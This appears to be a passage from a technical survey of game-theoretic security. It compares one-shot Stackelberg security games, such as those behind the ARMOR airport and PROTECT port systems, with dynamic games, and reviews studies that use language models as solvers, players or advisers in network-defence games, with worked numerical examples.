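In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could replace the solver. In their game, the defender places one honeypot on a link in a network of 8 to 25 machines, and the attacker chooses a route to a valuable target. When a machine leaves the network, the defender needs new probabilities for placing the honeypot on each link.

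Researchers used a linear program to solve thousands of matrix games, one for each network. They trained six openly available language models on about a thousand of the solutions and tested them on 1,524 others. This approach does not solve the dynamic game, because the models learn the best odds for the current network, and those odds do not depend on which machines might leave later.

The table shows exploitability, separating cases in which the missing machine had been on one of the attacker's routes from those in which it had not:

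| Source of the odds | All cases | Machine on a route | Machine not on a route | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 9 | 7 | 11 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 217 | 433 | 91 | 72% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, trained | 257 | 480 | 128 | 72% |
| Equal odds for every link | 480 | 451 | 497 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, untrained | 511 | 531 | 499 | 57% |

Training reduced exploitability for all six models, and five of them beat equal odds overall, while none of the untrained models did. But the improvement came almost entirely from cases where the attacker's routes had not changed. When the routes had changed, Mistral was only slightly better than equal odds, and the other five trained models were worse.

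One possible explanation is that Sayed and colleagues assigned individual cases, rather than whole networks, to training or testing, so most test networks had probably appeared in training with a different machine missing. If the missing machine is not on any route, the best place for the honeypot is essentially unchanged, and a model could do well by repeating the placement it learned in training.

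Many answers were also unusable because the probabilities did not add up to 1 or the list had the wrong length. The models didn't save time either, as Mistral took 2.8 seconds per answer and the linear program took 0.1. Sayed and colleagues expect language models to become faster than the solver in games with more honeypots, but they tested only one. The proprietary models in the study were all low-cost versions, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do. A model that can run programs could also call the solver instead.

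### Language models as players and advisers

Language models can also play directly. *COHORT* (2026) describes earlier work in which general-purpose language models attacked a simulated network at least as successfully as agents trained for it. Learned defenders are hard to move from one network to another, so a player that needs no new training could be useful. But an attacker that does as well as trained agents may still fall short of a best response.

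*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses a language model to propose the rewards for training a defender, for example to make it more proactive. It then compares how the resulting defenders behave against stealthy and aggressive attackers. However, changing the rewards changes the game, so a defender that earns more under the new rewards may not protect the network any better.

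Alias Robotics, which develops AI agents for security testing, combines a language model with a game solver. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns its activity logs into an attack graph of at most 25 nodes. A solver finds the equilibrium of a game in which the defender inspects one node while the attacker advances along a route. The language model summarises the result as advice for the agent, and the system repeats the process about every 80 tool uses.

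The company reports that this advice raised the agent's rate of breaking into a test system from 20.0 to 42.9 per cent. The test was 44 runs against one well-known flaw, so a few lucky successes could account for much of the difference. It also measured only attacks. In separate contests that included defence, a team whose attacker and defender shared one graph won 52 per cent of one set of matches, compared with 29 per cent for a team without the advice.

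Even if these gains hold up, they don't show that the agent plays an equilibrium of the real contest. The solver treats each graph as a separate game and doesn't plan for how the graph will change. The numbers on the graph's links are based on how many messages and how much computing the agent needed to find a flaw, not on measured chances of success. The solver's answer may therefore be useful for deciding where to look next, but its "success probability" is not a reliable estimate of whether an attack will work.

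## How these games differ from one-shot security games

The best-known game-theoretic security systems at airports and ports use a simpler model, the Stackelberg security game. The defender commits to a randomised guard schedule, the attacker strikes once, and the game ends. The model contains only one attack, even if an airport draws a new schedule from the same probabilities every day for years.

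### The one-shot model

Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, describe the standard version:

1. The defender chooses odds over all the possible ways to assign its guards to targets.
2. The attacker learns these odds by surveillance, but cannot see which assignment the defender has drawn for the day.
3. The attacker strikes one target.

In a one-shot security game, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. A guard at the target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides' payoffs need not be exact opposites. The usual solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

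Sinha and colleagues give an example with two guards and four targets. In the payoff columns, the first number applies if a guard is at the target and the second applies if no guard is there.

| Target | Defender's payoffs | Attacker's payoffs | Chance of a guard | Defender's expected payoff from a strike here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1, −2 | −4, 2 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
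| 3 | 0, −3 | −4, 4 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2, −10 | −5, 10 | 0.67 | −4.67 |

If each guard can go to any target, the defender can find these odds without listing every assignment. With no guards, the attacker would strike target 4 for a payoff of 10. Guarding it 40 per cent of the time lowers the attacker's expected payoff there to 4, the same as at target 3. The defender then guards both more often until each is worth 2, the same as target 2, and continues in this way until the guards' time runs out, when all four targets are worth 0 to the attacker. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) introduced this approach for very large games.

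The attacker breaks the tie by striking target 1, which gives the defender an expected payoff of −0.5. The defender can make the attacker strictly prefer target 1 by guarding it slightly less and the others slightly more. But if the model is wrong about the attacker's payoffs and the attacker strikes target 4, the defender's expected payoff is −4.67.

The problem is harder when guards have to follow schedules. An air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, so one assignment covers at least two flights. The coverage probabilities that look right for individual flights may therefore be impossible to achieve with any mix of real schedules. According to *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), the best exact method for scheduling air marshals could handle up to 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day.

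Schedules also affect whether the defender needs to know if the attacker has been watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if a guard can always skip some of the targets on its schedule, any optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender can then use the same strategy against an attacker who has not observed it. Airport checkpoints meet this condition, but air marshals do not, because they cannot skip a leg of a tour.

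In one of their examples, a single guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender would much rather have the attacker strike target 1 than target 2. If the guard covers the first pair half the time, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. The Nash strategy covers that pair all the time, so the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2. In their randomly generated games, however, the two solutions almost never conflicted.

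### Results in Los Angeles and Boston

A program called ARMOR began scheduling road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. Before that, police kept one checkpoint in place all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence, so an observer could predict where the next one would be. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence on whether ARMOR made the airport safer.

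In the model, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule protect the terminals better than six dogs that visit every terminal equally often. This comparison assumes that the model's payoffs and its description of the attacker are correct. In laboratory games against human players, ARMOR's probabilities also did better than equal probabilities.

The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops. But a larger budget had also allowed them to run several checkpoints at once, which could explain these finds even if the odds had not improved. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints. Taylor and colleagues add that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly, since that would require counting attacks that did not happen.

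The US Coast Guard has used a similar system, PROTECT, in the Port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, say that earlier systems, including ARMOR, did not assume opposed payoffs, partly because an attacker might welcome the publicity from a failed attack. PROTECT started with a zero-sum game because estimating separate payoffs for the attacker takes more work.

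However, PROTECT does not use a maximin strategy, because it assumes an attacker who makes mistakes. This attacker is more likely to attack better targets but does not always choose the best one. In simulations, the resulting patrols did better than maximin patrols against a range of such attackers, but they offer a weaker guarantee against an attacker who makes no mistakes.

An and colleagues compare patrol records from before and after the change. Before, the Coast Guard patrolled much less on one day of the week and much more on another. Afterwards, there was no longer a day with so few patrols, and coverage of the more valuable areas became steady. A Coast Guard team that plays attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and boat crews reported more illicit activity even though they had no extra boats.

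According to the records, the patrols became less predictable. The other results are harder to attribute to the odds, since crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol and may have reported more because they were looking harder.

### Comparing the models

| | One-shot security game | Dynamic game |
|---|---|---|
| State | None, because each target's payoffs are fixed | Changes during play, for example as machines fall to the attacker |
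| Number of attacks | One | Often many, or one attack with many steps |
| What the attacker learns | The odds, before striking | Depends on the model; in one-sided games, everything except the defender's current action |
| What the defender learns | Nothing before the strike | Signals such as alerts, or the whole state |
| Defender's response | None after the day's draw | Can depend on everything the defender has seen |
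| Payoffs | Usually general-sum | Usually zero-sum |
| Size of problem solved | Hundreds of flights with tours, and far more targets without them | Up to a few thousand states for near-exact solutions of one-sided games |

The difference in payoffs is partly due to computation. In the one-shot game, the attacker's response is a choice of target, so solving one linear program per response is practical even if the payoffs are not opposed. In a dynamic game, the attacker's response is a plan for every situation that might arise, and there can be too many plans to solve a program for each. Bošanský and Čermák's *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* extends commitment to games in which the players observe and react to each other, but most work on dynamic games avoids the difficulty by assuming opposed payoffs.

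Adding a target to a simple one-shot game adds one probability to the solution, while adding a turn to a dynamic game multiplies its size. Bošanský (2018), in *Algorithms for Solving Dynamic Games with Imperfect Information*, shows this with a game in which two players fight for control of the machines in a small network:

| Turns | Positions in the game tree | Full linear program | Double-oracle method |
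|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,685 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 4 | 495,205 | 23 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 5 | 16,715,941 | no result | 508 seconds |

Bošanský also explains why the defender should not repeat a one-shot strategy in this game. Some machines can be reached only through others. If the defender fails to regain such a machine, it learns that the attacker also holds a machine on the way there. A defender that acts on the same fixed odds every round does not use that information.

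### What the one-shot odds cost

The foothold example shows how much a defender can lose by ignoring the future. The defender loses 3 if a strike on A succeeds and 1 if a strike on B succeeds, but a successful strike on B also gives the attacker a foothold, which raises the total loss from B to 3. After any other result, the same game repeats with a discount factor of 1/2.

A one-shot model includes only the immediate losses of 3 and 1, so the defender's optimal strategy in it is to guard A with probability 0.75. Suppose the defender uses this strategy at every stage and the attacker knows it. Let W be the defender's expected total payoff.

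If the attacker always strikes A, it succeeds a quarter of the time, and play continues either way:

W = 0.25 × (−3) + W/2, so W = −1.5.

If the attacker always strikes B, it succeeds three quarters of the time, and play continues only after a failure:

W = 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × W/2, so W = −2.25/0.875 ≈ −2.57.

Switching between the targets does not help the attacker. From W = −2.57, striking A once and then returning to B would give −0.75 − 1.29 = −2.04, which is better for the defender. The one-shot odds therefore yield −2.57, while the dynamic optimum, which guards A with probability 0.618, yields −2.29. The defender loses about 12 per cent more by using the one-shot odds.

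The one-shot model leaves out the effect of each strike on the rest of the game. It may seem enough to correct the price of B from 1 to 3, but that makes matters worse. The two targets then look equally valuable, so the defender splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker responds by always striking A, and

W = 0.5 × (−3) + W/2, so W = −3.

The corrected value of B does not account for the attacker giving up all further attacks by taking B. Including this loss lowers the value to 1.85, which gives the right odds, but the modeller can calculate this figure only by solving the dynamic game.

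How much worse the one-shot odds do in a dynamic game depends on how long the contest lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, they give a payoff of −18.4, compared with −16.8 for the dynamic optimum.

### More than one attack

An attacker who can strike several times may learn from the first strike where the guard is. *What game are we playing?* (2018) includes such a game, in which a company assigns security analysts to systems in the morning and cannot move them during the day, when the attacker makes one or two attempts.

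In the game with one guard and two targets, suppose the guard stays in one place all day and the attacker has two strikes. The attacker can strike A first. If that strike fails, the guard must be at A, so the attacker uses the second strike to destroy B. The attacker therefore always destroys the unguarded target. If the defender guards A with the one-shot probability of 3/4, the average loss is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, while always guarding A loses only 1. Randomising protects the defender only if the attacker can't discover the result of the draw in time to use it.

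If the guard can move after the first strike, the best expected loss is 0.975, as in the two-night version of the game. Moving the guard helps little here because the defender should nearly always start at A anyway. It can help more if there are many targets or if an attack reveals where the next one is likely to come.

*Tackling Sequential Attacks in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who plans a series of attacks and a defender who reassigns guards after observing each one. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so the paper's algorithms use properties of the equilibrium to store histories and strategies more compactly. *Using One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games for Solving Zero-Sum Security Games* (Tomášek, Bošanský and Nguyen, 2020) reports that these algorithms could still handle at most two attacks.

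Tomášek and colleagues restrict the problem to zero-sum payoffs and treat it as a one-sided game, so they can use heuristic search value iteration with a compact description of what the defender does not know. They tested an exact version and one that simplifies how the defender can reassign its guards. The simplified version could handle larger games and typically still found good strategies. *Double-Oracle Deep Reinforcement Learning for Handling Exponential Action Space* (Tan, 2022) instead uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses for the double-oracle method.

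In another variant, only the attacker adapts. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Russell Tan (2026) studies a defender who divides its resources among the obstacles in a network before the attack begins. The attacker tries one obstacle at a time and can switch routes after each success or failure. The number of possible plans grows exponentially, but if the network consists of pieces joined end to end or side by side, the attacker's best plan is simply to score each available obstacle and always try the one with the highest score.

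A computer can find these scores in polynomial time, and can also calculate how a small change in the defence would affect the attacker's payoff. The defender can use that calculation to improve its allocation step by step. This model suits defences that take months to change, such as the layout of a network, but it cannot show the value of responding to an alert.

A one-shot game can model an attacker who hits several targets at once, but the defender's best strategy to commit to may then no longer be an equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues found that the two strategies differed in a relatively large share of their test games, so the defender needs to know whether the attacker has watched the guards.

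### Targets whose value changes

Some targets change in value on a known schedule. In *Computing Optimal Mixed Strategies for Security Games with Dynamic Payoffs*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2015) study sites such as tourist attractions, where the number of visitors rises and falls during the day. The defender can plan for these changes because the attacker does not affect them.

Planning is harder when the attacker causes the change in target values. *When Players Affect Target Values* (Wang, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two wildlife zones worth 2 and 1 to poachers. Rangers can patrol one zone a day, and the one-shot solution sends them to the first zone with probability 2/3. But poachers can build a camp in the second zone, which raises its value from 1 to 2 after one day of work and to 4 after two. A patrol destroys whatever the poachers have built.

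A poacher who never builds expects to gain 2/3 a day in either zone. Suppose instead that the poacher builds in the second zone for two days and then hunts there every day until a patrol arrives. The camp is complete on any given day if no patrol came on the previous two days, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. The hunt succeeds if no patrol comes that day either, so the average gain is

4/9 × 2/3 × 4 ≈ 1.19.

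With fixed odds, the poacher gains nearly 80 per cent more than the one-shot model predicts. The model sets those odds for a zone worth 1, and each patrol is drawn independently of earlier ones, which makes long gaps between patrols common. A ranger who keeps track of past patrols can avoid leaving the second zone unpatrolled for too long.

Wang and colleagues model poaching as a one-sided zero-sum game. The poacher knows every zone's value and where the rangers went last, while the rangers learn only the values of the zones they visit. With eight zones, two patrols and three possible values per zone, the game has 20,412 states and more than 9.7 million transitions.

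The program shrinks the game by keeping every state that is possible after the patrol the rangers have just made. After any other patrol, it assumes that each unvisited zone already has its highest value. This leaves 756 states and 347,004 transitions. It also makes the future look worse for the rangers than it is, so the calculated payoff is a lower bound on what they could achieve in the full game.

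In their tests, the original method could handle fewer than 2,000 states within 30 minutes. With the smaller game and a few other shortcuts, the program handled an example with 20,412 states in about 14 minutes. The resulting defence was worse than the optimum in games small enough to solve both ways, and it is unknown how much worse it is in the large ones. The tests also used discount factors of only 0.60 and 0.75, which correspond to average lengths of 2.5 and 4 rounds, very short for a model of poachers who may spend weeks preparing.

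### Repeated commitment

A defender can also play a series of one-shot games, revising the odds after each attack. This helps if the attacker has stable habits that the defender can learn. But *Sequential Manipulative Attacks in Security Games* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) considers an attacker who plans several rounds of attacks to mislead the defender. The defender treats each round as a one-shot game, while the attacker treats the whole series as one dynamic game. An attack that gains little now can be worthwhile if it leads the defender to move guards away from a better target in a later round.

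Keeping the odds fixed prevents this manipulation, but the attacker can still vary its behaviour from round to round. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari show how much this matters in their game, where a client hides a real quantum computation among test rounds and draws the position of the trap afresh in each test. In the example with two critical positions and four lesser ones, suppose there are 31 tests. A server that tampers in the same way every time has at most about a 1.4 per cent chance of ruining the result undetected. If the server can choose when to tamper, they prove only that the chance is at most 10 per cent. Adding tests reduces the first figure exponentially, but the second only in inverse proportion to the number of tests.

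### When to use the one-shot model

The one-shot model is better if a single attack decides the contest and the defender learns nothing useful before it ends. A hijacking may fit, since air marshals on other flights cannot change planes after it begins. A dynamic model would then add states and signals that do not affect the best defence, and would make a realistic flight schedule harder to include. A single attack can still require a dynamic model if it takes several steps and a patrol can interrupt it, because the defender's movements during the attack then matter.

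The one-shot model also makes it easier to use good information about an attacker who values the targets differently from the defender. In the example with four targets, a defender who considers only its own losses can guarantee −2 but no better, because a strike on target 4 leaves it with −2 even when that target is guarded. The optimal commitment gives −0.5 if the attacker's payoffs are as expected, but could give −4.67 if they are not.

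A cautious defender can get most of the benefit with much less risk by always guarding target 4 and randomly assigning the second guard to target 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.26 and 0.45. This still guarantees at least −2 whatever the attacker wants. If the attacker's payoffs are as expected, target 1 is again one of its best options, and the defender gets about −0.71. A zero-sum model would not single out these probabilities, because it treats every strategy that guarantees −2 as equally good.
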